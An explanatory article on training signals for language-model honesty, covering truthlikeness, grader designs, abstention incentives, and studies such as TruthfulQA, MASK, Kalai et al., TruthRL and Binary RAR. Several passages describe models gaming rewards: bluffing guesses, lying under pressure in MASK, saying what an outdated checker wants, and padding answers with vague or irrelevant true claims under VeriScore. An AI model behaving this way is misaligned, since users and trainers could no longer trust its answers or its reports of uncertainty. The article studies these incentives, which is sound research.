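# Should training signals for honesty measure degrees of closeness to truth?

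## What is the difference between being true, being close to the truth, being informative and being honest?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words come next. Companies train these models further to turn them into assistants, partly to stop them from saying false things. They score the model's answers and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This score is the training signal. For factual accuracy, it is often 1 if a checker finds no error in the answer and 0 if it finds any. A small error therefore scores the same as a large one, and an error-free answer that says little scores the same as one that says a lot.

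Trainers could instead reward an answer for being nearly right. Philosophers have worked since the early 1960s on what "nearly right" means, under the names truthlikeness and verisimilitude. Whether their idea helps make a model honest is less obvious, because honesty, accuracy, informativeness and closeness to the truth are different properties, and an answer can easily have one without another.

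### Eight planets

The solar system has eight planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses that number to introduce the subject, with the following answers.

| Answer to "How many planets are there?" | True? | Close to the whole truth? | How much does it rule out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | Yes, one planet off | Every number but one |
| 9 billion | No | No | Every number but one |
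| Between 7 and 9 | Yes | Yes | All but three numbers |
| 0 or more | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Any number except 9 | Yes | Arguably less close than "9" | One number |

The solar system has eight planets, so "any number except 9" is a true answer to the question of how many it has. Someone who believed only that would know almost nothing about the solar system, while someone who believed the false answer "9" would be off by one planet. Some falsehoods therefore seem closer to the truth than some truths, and a true-or-false label cannot represent this difference.

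The right-hand column shows informativeness, meaning how many possibilities an answer excludes. Suppose someone knows only that the number is from 0 to 15 and treats all sixteen values as equally likely. A standard measure of information is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability, before anyone checks, that the answer is true. "Between 7 and 9" covers three values, so it carries about 2.4 bits. "9" covers one value and carries 4 bits. "Any number except 9" covers fifteen and carries less than a tenth of a bit, and "0 or more" carries none. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is actually true, so "9" carries exactly as many bits as the correct answer, "8".

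The more informative a claim is, the less likely it is to be true, so rewarding truth alone favors uninformative answers. Karl Popper, the philosopher who first tried to define truthlikeness, drew attention to this trade-off in scientific theories. Someone who wants only to avoid error should say as little as possible, and the best answer to a "how many" question would be "0 or more".

Truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth, depends on more than truth and informativeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "ten planets" and "ten billion planets" are both false and about equally informative, but the second is much further from the truth. Any account of truthlikeness therefore needs some notion of distance between possibilities, and philosophers still disagree about how to define it.

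Probability measures how likely an answer is on someone's evidence, whereas truthlikeness measures how similar the answer is to the facts, regardless of the evidence. New evidence can change the probability that there are nine planets, but it doesn't change how close nine is to the true number, eight. One answer can even be closer to the truth than another but less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the complete true answer to a question as the extreme case. No answer is closer to the truth, but it is the least probable of all the true answers because it is the most specific.

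The same supplement distinguishes truthlikeness from vagueness with the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is clearly false but very close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague because "tall" has no sharp boundary, and at his height it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Even if it counts as true to a fairly high degree, it is further from the whole truth about Alan's height than the precise false claim.

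People who complain that a chatbot is vague usually mean that its answers are coarse or hedged. "Between 7 and 9 planets" is coarse, though its boundaries are sharp. Coarseness is a matter of granularity, which is how fine an answer is (a day, a year or a century, for example). "Probably 9" is hedged. The word "probably" lowers the speaker's commitment but leaves the content, nine planets, as precise and as false as before. Vague words, such as "tall", have borderline cases. A model trained to avoid errors might turn to coarse answers, hedges or vague words, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

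### Honesty is about the speaker

Unlike everything discussed so far, honesty depends on how an answer relates to the speaker's mind rather than to the world. An honest speaker says what it believes and conveys how sure it is, whereas a truthful speaker says what is true.

Someone who learned at school that there are nine planets, and never heard that astronomers had demoted Pluto, is being honest when they say "nine", even though the answer is false. If the same person still believes there are nine but writes "eight" in a quiz because the quizmaster seems to want that answer, they are being dishonest even though the answer is true.

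Calibration is a third property, and it belongs to a whole set of answers. A speaker is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. This requires little knowledge. On a list of yes/no questions with as many yeses as noes, a speaker who answers "50% yes" every time is perfectly calibrated and tells the listener nothing. Calibration doesn't strictly require honesty either. If a model's internal credence (the probability it gives to a claim) is 95% on questions where it is right only 70% of the time, its developer could train it to say "70%". Listeners would be better off, but unless the training also changed the credence, the model would no longer be reporting it.

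A score that compares answers with the facts is therefore a proxy for honesty. When the model's belief is true, saying what it believes earns the mark and lying loses it. When the belief is false, an honest answer loses the mark and a lie can earn it. Stating its beliefs is often still the model's best bet, because it cannot tell which of them are false, but this depends on the checker. If the model believes that there are eight planets and has learned that its checker relies on an old encyclopedia, the answer that earns the mark is "nine".

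### How a score changes a model

The proxy matters because of what trainers do with it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward, and an algorithm shifts the model's internal settings so that answers with higher rewards become more probable. Over many rounds this can push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Trainers commonly guard against it with a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure). The quantity to maximise is then

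$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model would have given it, and both averages run over the answers of the model in training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would give some answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, each appearance of that answer costs $0.1 \times \ln 50$, or about 0.39, to set against a reward of at most 1. The penalty limits how far the model moves from where it started. Whether it moves towards the truth is up to the reward.

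To compute a factual reward for a long answer, trainers commonly have a second model split the text into atomic claims, short statements of one piece of information each. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1868, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. A checker then looks for evidence on each. Curie was born in 1867, so the evidence supports two of the three claims. The answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is two thirds, and its pass/fail label is 0. Both numbers would be the same if the sentence had given her birth year as 1968. Splitting an answer into claims gives partial credit for the correct ones, but it doesn't distinguish an error of one year from an error of 101 years.

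### "No comment" as a perfect score

Researchers encountered the conflict between truth and informativeness well before they began to train on such scores. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

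"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting a false statement. "No comment," "I don't know" and true but irrelevant statements all qualified. The paper acknowledged that a model could therefore be perfectly truthful by answering "No comment" to every question, so people separately judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

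With a prompt that encouraged care, the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so 37% were true but uninformative. The human participant had internet access and about two minutes a question, and 94% of their answers were true and 87% were both true and informative. Changing the prompt considerably affected the model's truthfulness but hardly changed the share of answers that were both true and informative, so almost all the truthfulness gained from a better prompt came from uninformative answers. Larger models were generally less truthful but more informative than smaller ones of the same family. On the mirror question, for example, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative.

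Lin and colleagues also scored statements between 0 and 1, then reduced the scores to true or false for their main results. They interpreted each score as the probability that the statement is true, so a graded score need not measure closeness to the truth. On a probability scale, "9 planets" and "9 billion planets" should both score near zero, even though the first is much closer to the truth.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been on the public web since 2021, so newer models can learn them in training. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that simple rules could pick most of the right answers in the multiple-choice version without using the question, and the benchmark's creators then issued a revised version.

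The benchmark did not test honesty in the strict sense, because it compared answers with the world and not with the model's beliefs. Lin and colleagues explained in a footnote that, given the interpretability research of the time, it would be hard to determine systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer. Ren and colleagues tried to get round this in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They first asked a model a question in neutral settings and took a consistent reply as its belief. Then they put the model under pressure to say otherwise, for instance by giving it the role of a publicist with something to hide, and compared the two statements. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest, which is good evidence that the two properties differ in practice. However, the "belief" is itself something the model said, so a model that misreports consistently will pass. An evasive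 reply doesn't count as a lie either, so "No comment" passes again.

### What the laboratories ask for

The companies that train the leading models publish documents describing the behaviour they want. Anthropic issued a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think and not just what to do. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, consists more of rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) announced the present version, dated October 29, 2026, which reorganised the document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is a standard for honesty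 because it refers to the model's own knowledge and doubts. Checking the model's answers against an encyclopedia cannot fully test whether it meets that standard.

The version from a year earlier was more detailed. In it, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. His judgment is some reason to think the ranking still reflects the company's aims, though it isn't evidence about the current wording.

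To turn OpenAI's ranking into a training signal, a developer has to give each outcome a score, and the choice of scores affects when the model hedges. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, score 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1. To maximize its expected score, a model should stay silent when its credence in its best answer is below about 38%, hedge between 38% and 71%, and answer confidently above that. If the second score drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the order stays the same, but the model should now stay silent below 50% and answer confidently above it, so it never gains by hedging. These scores are invented, but they show that a developer could follow OpenAI's ranking exactly and still train a model never to hedge.

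OpenAI's own examples make finer distinctions than the ranking. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a text, and the hash of the word "hello" is all over the web. A model that gives this hash correctly but adds "if I remember correctly" has committed a minor fault, since it had no reason to doubt. A wrong answer to a hard competition problem is also a minor fault, provided the model names the assumption it is unsure of. But a hedged guess at the hash of an obscure word is a violation. A flawed solution with its weak step marked can still help the reader, whereas a wrong hash is useless.

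None of the five outcomes is for near misses, so a confident "9" and a confident "9 billion" both rank lowest. OpenAI had a separate rule for coarse answers. When the model is unsure of a quantity, it should use round numbers or approximate terms, and it may give a range. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable, but "127" violates the rule. The rule sensibly matches the precision of the answer to what the model knows, but it doesn't limit how wide a range may be, so the model could give an even safer answer by saying "between 1 and 10,000".

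## Which answers does a pass/fail label reward?

A range as wide as "between 1 and 10,000" is safe only if the grader accepts wide ranges, and not all graders do. Suppose someone asks a model for a person's date of birth, and its best guess is 14 March 1902. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to that exact day, 0.9 to the year 1902 and 0.99 to the twentieth century. It can name the day, the year or the century, or it can say "I don't know". The right choice depends on how the grader scores "I don't know" and less precise answers.

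### One birth date, four graders

The simplest grader compares the answer with a reference date. It gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Naming the day has an expected score of 0.3 and the other answers always score 0, so the model should guess the day. It should guess even if it thought the day had a one in a hundred chance of being right.

Another grader looks only for errors and gives a score of 1 if it finds none. If it catches every error, the day scores 0.3 on average, the year 0.9 and the century 0.99. "I don't know" contains nothing false, so it always scores 1, which is more than the other three answers average.

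A third grader gives +1 for a true answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, and it accepts coarse answers as true. An answer with credence $p$ has an expected score of $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$, so giving the century has the highest expected score, 0.98.

A fourth grading scheme uses the same three scores but counts a true, imprecise answer as no answer. Giving only the year now earns nothing if the year is right and loses a point if it is wrong, so the model does best by not answering.

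| Grader | Day | Year | Century | "I don't know" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Day |
| 1 unless there is an error | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | "I don't know" |
| +1/0/−1, coarse answers accepted | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 | Century |
| +1/0/−1, coarse true answers score 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | "I don't know" |

The first two graders both give labels with only two values, pass and fail, but one teaches the model to guess and the other teaches it to say nothing. The behavior a pass/fail label rewards therefore depends on how the grader treats abstentions and coarse answers.

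The third grader would still favor the century if it penalized errors more harshly. If a false answer loses $L$ points instead of 1, the expected score is $p - L(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ whatever the value of $L$. Coarser answers are more likely to be true, so a grader that scores all true answers alike will always favor the coarsest one it accepts. The year could score higher than the century only if the grader rewarded informativeness as well as truth.

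None of the four graders gives credit for a near miss, though the model assigns a 0.6 probability to its guess having the right year but the wrong day.

The winning answers also report the model's beliefs poorly. Stating the day without a caveat suggests far more confidence than 0.3, while "I don't know" leaves out the year, which the model is fairly sure of. An honest and helpful reply would be something like "I'm fairly sure it was 1902, possibly 14 March".

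With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, a trained model may still give answers other than the best-scoring one. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability and $r(y)$ is the expected reward. Suppose the original model names the day 60% of the time, the year 25% and the century 5%, and abstains 10% of the time. Under the error-only grader with $\beta = 0.1$, the day falls to about 0.2%, while the year rises to 39%, the century to 19% and abstention to 42%. The year remains likely because it scores only 0.1 less than abstention. With $\beta = 0.001$, the model would almost always abstain.

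### Ten claims at once

Long answers are more likely to fail under the error-only label. Suppose a biography contains ten independent claims and the model has a credence of 0.9 in each. On average nine will be true, but the biography passes only if all ten are, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Cutting it to five claims raises the chance of passing to 59%, and cutting it to one raises it to 90%.

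The model can also replace each of its ten claims with a less specific one that it is 99% confident in, and then all ten are true about 90% of the time. Binary RAR, a training method that sets the reward by checking a whole answer against retrieved documents, uses this kind of all-or-nothing label.

The 35% figure depends on the ten claims being independent. If they are all true or false together, for example because they all depend on whether the model confused two people with the same name, the biography passes 90% of the time. Whether or not the claims are independent, deleting or weakening one never lowers the chance of passing, because a set of claims can't be more likely to be entirely true than a smaller or weaker set that follows from it.

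Scoring the whole biography +1, 0 or −1 makes little difference. A biography with ten claims has an expected score of about −0.3, which is worse than the 0 for saying nothing. The expected score is positive only with six claims or fewer, and it is highest with one.

### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist partly because most tests grade like the exact-match grader. They compared models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Students who are unsure lose nothing by bluffing, and their bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when they know only that the date was in autumn.

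Suppose a grader scores every answer 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, and the model assigns probability 1 to some answer on a finite list scoring 1. At least one answer on the list must then have a probability above zero of scoring 1. However low that probability is, the answer's expected score is higher than the 0 for abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice. This proof relies on abstentions scoring 0, so it doesn't apply to the error-only grader.

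Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks used right/wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below an otherwise fair reply with factual errors. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if no benchmark is used directly as its reward.

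The paper also argued that models would make false statements even if the text they learned from contained none. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This argument extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the earlier framework has no semantic notion of truth, since it counts any statement that the source of the training documents could produce as a "fact". It therefore treats a birthday that is one day off as a hallucination to the same degree as one that is six months off.

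### Stating the price of an error

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed is to add a confidence threshold $t$ to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with credence $p$,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p>t$$

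so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.)

The threshold determines whether a model should answer but not how precisely. Kalai and colleagues wanted the model to give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident. For the birth date, that is the day at a threshold of 0.25, the year at 0.75 and the century at 0.95. But the score doesn't reward usefulness. At a threshold of 0.75, if the grader accepts coarse answers, the century has a higher expected score (0.96) than the year (0.6). If the grader accepts only exact dates, the model should say nothing at that threshold.

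In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under ordinary grading, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often, with 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Accuracy alone therefore ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the models were told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

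They then tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This method lowered accuracy for all four models (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When scoring subtracted 1 for each error, the method raised all four models' scores, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

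Without the consistency check, telling the models about the penalty improved all four models' scores. Grok 4, for example, scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Even so, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that users rarely state a threshold in real questions. In the 2025 version, they called right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because the categories don't account for how large an error is or how unsure the model was. In the later version, they noted that overestimating an elevator's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. A threshold can increase the penalty for errors in general, but it can't penalize a large error more than a small one.

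### TruthRL's three scores

The Kalai experiments changed how people test models, while *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar score as a reward in training. One version gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differed only in giving 0 for an abstention, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. With two scores, both get −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. With three scores, the abstention gets 0, which is above average, so the model learns to abstain. If the other answer is right instead, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. A score of 0 can therefore encourage the model to abstain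 on questions it can't answer and discourage it from abstaining on questions it can.

The researchers trained on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without retrieved documents.

| Documents? | Reward | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
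| No | Two scores | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | Three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two scores | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three scores | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-score reward almost eliminated abstentions, as expected from its incentives. Without documents, it increased both right and wrong answers. The three-score reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both settings. Without documents, it did so almost entirely by replacing them with "I don't know", since right answers fell slightly. With documents, right answers also rose.

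Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions when an abstention scored −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. Abstention should rise with this score, because a model that maximizes its expected score would answer only when its credence exceeded 25%, 50% and 75% respectively.

They concluded that a score of 0 for abstentions worked best. But their main measure was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average of the three-score reward itself. The best score for an abstention depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. If it were worth half a point, the model trained at +0.5 would score higher, by about 51.6 to 49.2.

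How often the model answered also depended on the grader. When the researchers replaced the language model grader with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong, almost none right, and abstained on the rest. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a model is 90% confident in an answer but the checker accepts correct answers only half the time, its chance of a point is 45%, so it does better to abstain even though it is probably right.

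TruthRL's reward doesn't distinguish among right answers. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is that she never has, but has been nominated twice. A model that answered "0" got full marks, and mentioning the nominations would not have raised its score. Wrong answers also all get the same score. The judge is instructed to require a close match with the reference, so if a question asked for a full date, an answer giving only the correct year would probably be marked wrong. A model with the credences in the birth-date example would then do best to abstain, even though it is 90% sure of the year.

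### Does it help to say "probably"?

A model that guesses the day could be more honest by adding "probably" or "I'm not sure". Whether this changes its score depends on the grader's instructions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which uses a language model to mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one example from the grader's instructions, reproduced in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), an answer correctly names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double check. The grader should mark it correct. Under the same instructions, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a wrong answer that begins "I think" is still incorrect.

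Under these rules, hedging doesn't change the verdict as long as the answer still names a date. "14 March 1902" and "possibly 14 March 1902" both have a 30% chance of passing. Honesty about uncertainty therefore has no effect on the reward, and other parts of training will determine whether the model hedges.

Giving a less precise answer can change the verdict. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search, uses a version of the grader that counts an answer as not attempted if it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The correct year alone would presumably be counted as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on giving models lasting memory, used shorter grading instructions for SimpleQA, which count an incomplete answer as incorrect and one too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. Under those rules, "1902" could be marked incorrect, while a vaguer answer might be counted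 as not attempted.

An error-only checker leaves more room for hedging. Suppose it splits answers into claims before checking them, and a model writes "She may have been born on 14 March 1902". If the splitting step drops "may have", the hedge has no effect and the claim is probably false. If it keeps the words, the claim is only that the date is possible, which is very hard to refute. A model could then pass by adding "may" to every claim, including high-confidence ones, and readers could no longer use the word to identify uncertain claims.

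Hedges are already a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of several language models, found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The strength of an answer's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study didn't examine how the models had learned to hedge, but a grader that ignores hedges doesn't reward a model for keeping them to low-confidence answers.

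## What happened when models were trained on pass/fail factuality rewards?

Two research groups trained language models to write long answers, giving a reward of 1 to an answer with no factual errors and 0 to any other. In theory, such a reward favors answers that say little, and in one study the answers did become less detailed. In the other, the model dropped most of its false claims and kept nearly all of its correct ones.

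### Answers that covered less

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document to answer from, and the rest were ordinary requests that people had sent to chatbots.

A language model judge split each answer into sentences and labeled each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not in need of evidence. If the prompt came with a document, the judge had to find a passage in it that clearly supported the sentence. Otherwise, it could use general knowledge. An answer with no unsupported or contradicted sentences counted as "grounded" and received a reward of 1.

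To measure what the answers left out, the researchers needed a list of what each one should contain. Two language models wrote checklists of key points for every question, and a third merged them into one list of up to 25 points, some required and some optional. If an answer makes $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

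or simply 0.8 if the answer makes every required point and the list has no optional ones. Suppose a question has eight required points and four optional ones. An answer that makes six required points and all four optional ones scores 0.6, because optional points earn nothing until the required ones are complete. An answer with all eight required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

Wang and colleagues compared five rewards built from four quantities. $G$ is the pass/fail grounding label, $C$ is coverage, and $F$ is the number of supported sentences. $R$ is 1 if a judge instructed not to focus on factuality prefers the answer over one the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

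| Model | Reward | Grounded answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen | $G$ | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen | $G+0.1\ln(1+F)+0.1R$ | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen | $0.5G+0.5C$ | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1R$ | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
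| Qwen | $C$ | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek | None (original model) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | $G$ | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek | $G+0.1\ln(1+F)+0.1R$ | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5G+0.5C$ | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1R$ | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek | $C$ | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

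(The paper's appendix has the DeepSeek figures for the first two rewards the other way round. By that account, claims fell to 8.9 under $G$ alone, which hardly changes the result.)

The pass/fail reward nearly doubled the share of grounded answers from Qwen and more than doubled it for the DeepSeek model. Both models' answers also made fewer claims and covered fewer of the points they should have contained. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, but its answers still lost more than half their claims.

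Rewarding coverage alone, by contrast, more than doubled the length of Qwen's answers, to 36 claims, and fewer than one in ten of those claims was grounded.

The second reward in the table rises with the number of supported sentences, whether or not they answer the question. Going from 9 to 19 supported sentences adds about 0.07. After training, Qwen made more claims than the original model but covered slightly less of the checklist, which means much of the extra material missed the points on it.

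The mixed rewards give credit for particular content. With ten required points, each one adds 0.032 to the reward $0.5G+0.4C+0.1R$. Adding a point raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a grounded answer by less than 6.4 percentage points. An answer with an error loses the 0.5 for grounding, but the model can still gain by covering the remaining required points. The drawback is that a second error doesn't lower the reward further.

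On the DeepSeek model, rewarding grounding and coverage equally produced almost as many grounded answers as rewarding grounding alone, with far higher coverage. Rewarding coverage therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much, though on Qwen the same mix lost most of the gain in grounding.

The last two columns of the table show tests unlike the training tasks. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, graded against a checklist. In the creative writing test, a judge compares the model's text with a fixed competitor's. The pass/fail reward lowered both models' scores on both tests, and DeepSeek's fell to about a third of their original level or less. Only the three-part mixture improved both models on grounding and on both of these tests, and Wang and colleagues considered it the best compromise. Some of its gains, such as the rise from 4.6% to 5.8% in creative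 writing, are small enough to be due to chance.

Qwen scored highest on both tests when trained on the coverage reward alone, but both tests are poorly suited to revealing that reward's weakness. CL-bench uses checklists much like the ones in the reward, and a short story contains few facts to get wrong.

About 70% of the fall in Qwen's average coverage across four tests comes from one test, in which the model writes biographies from memory. Coverage on that test dropped from 0.39 to below 0.05 under all five rewards, including the one based only on coverage. The DeepSeek model scored about 0.05 on the same test before any training. Something other than the pass/fail label must explain most of Qwen's drop on this test, possibly a difference in how the researchers tested the original Qwen model.

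The effect of the pass/fail label itself is clearer on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models answer from a supplied document. The share of Qwen's answers that were grounded rose from 44% to 81%, while the number of claims fell from 9.5 to 4.6 and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. Qwen's coverage barely changed on the other two tests, but the DeepSeek model's coverage fell on all four.

### Answers that lost mainly their errors

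In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a more lenient label. For their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), they stored up to ten relevant web pages for each training prompt. A search program picked the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether they contradicted it. The reward was 0 if Qwen3-32B found a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a claim that the passages neither supported nor contradicted passed. The researchers also instructed Qwen3-32B not to count omissions as errors.

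When asked for biographies, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per answer before training, of which 8.8 were correct. After training it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. Claims that the evidence didn't support fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have removed almost five correct ones, so the model could distinguish its better claims from its worse ones.

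Counting correct claims can't show whether the claims became less specific, because "born in 1902" and "born in the twentieth century" each count as one. Chen and colleagues had some indirect evidence from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares replies to everyday requests and picks the better one. Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.9%. It would probably have fallen further if the answers had become empty, but it might not have if they had only left out a day and month, and many of the requests have little to do with facts.

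On short questions, the model learned to abstain. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. The shares of right answers below are calculated from the study's error rates and the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
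| PopQA | After Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | Original | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA | After Binary RAR | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Although "I don't know" always earned the full reward, the model still answered many questions, and it mostly abstained on those it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it to guess rather than abstain, it got 20.6% of PopQA right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 reports that training reduced Qwen3-8B's errors by 39.3% in long answers and 54.4% in short ones.

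Chen and colleagues also trained the models with VeriScore, a continuous reward based on the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. VeriScore reduced errors by less than the pass/fail reward did. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while Qwen3-4B's fell only from 41.7% to 38.4%. They found that the model raised its score by adding true but irrelevant statements and by replacing details with general statements. This evasive style appeared under the graded reward, although one might expect it from a pass/fail one.

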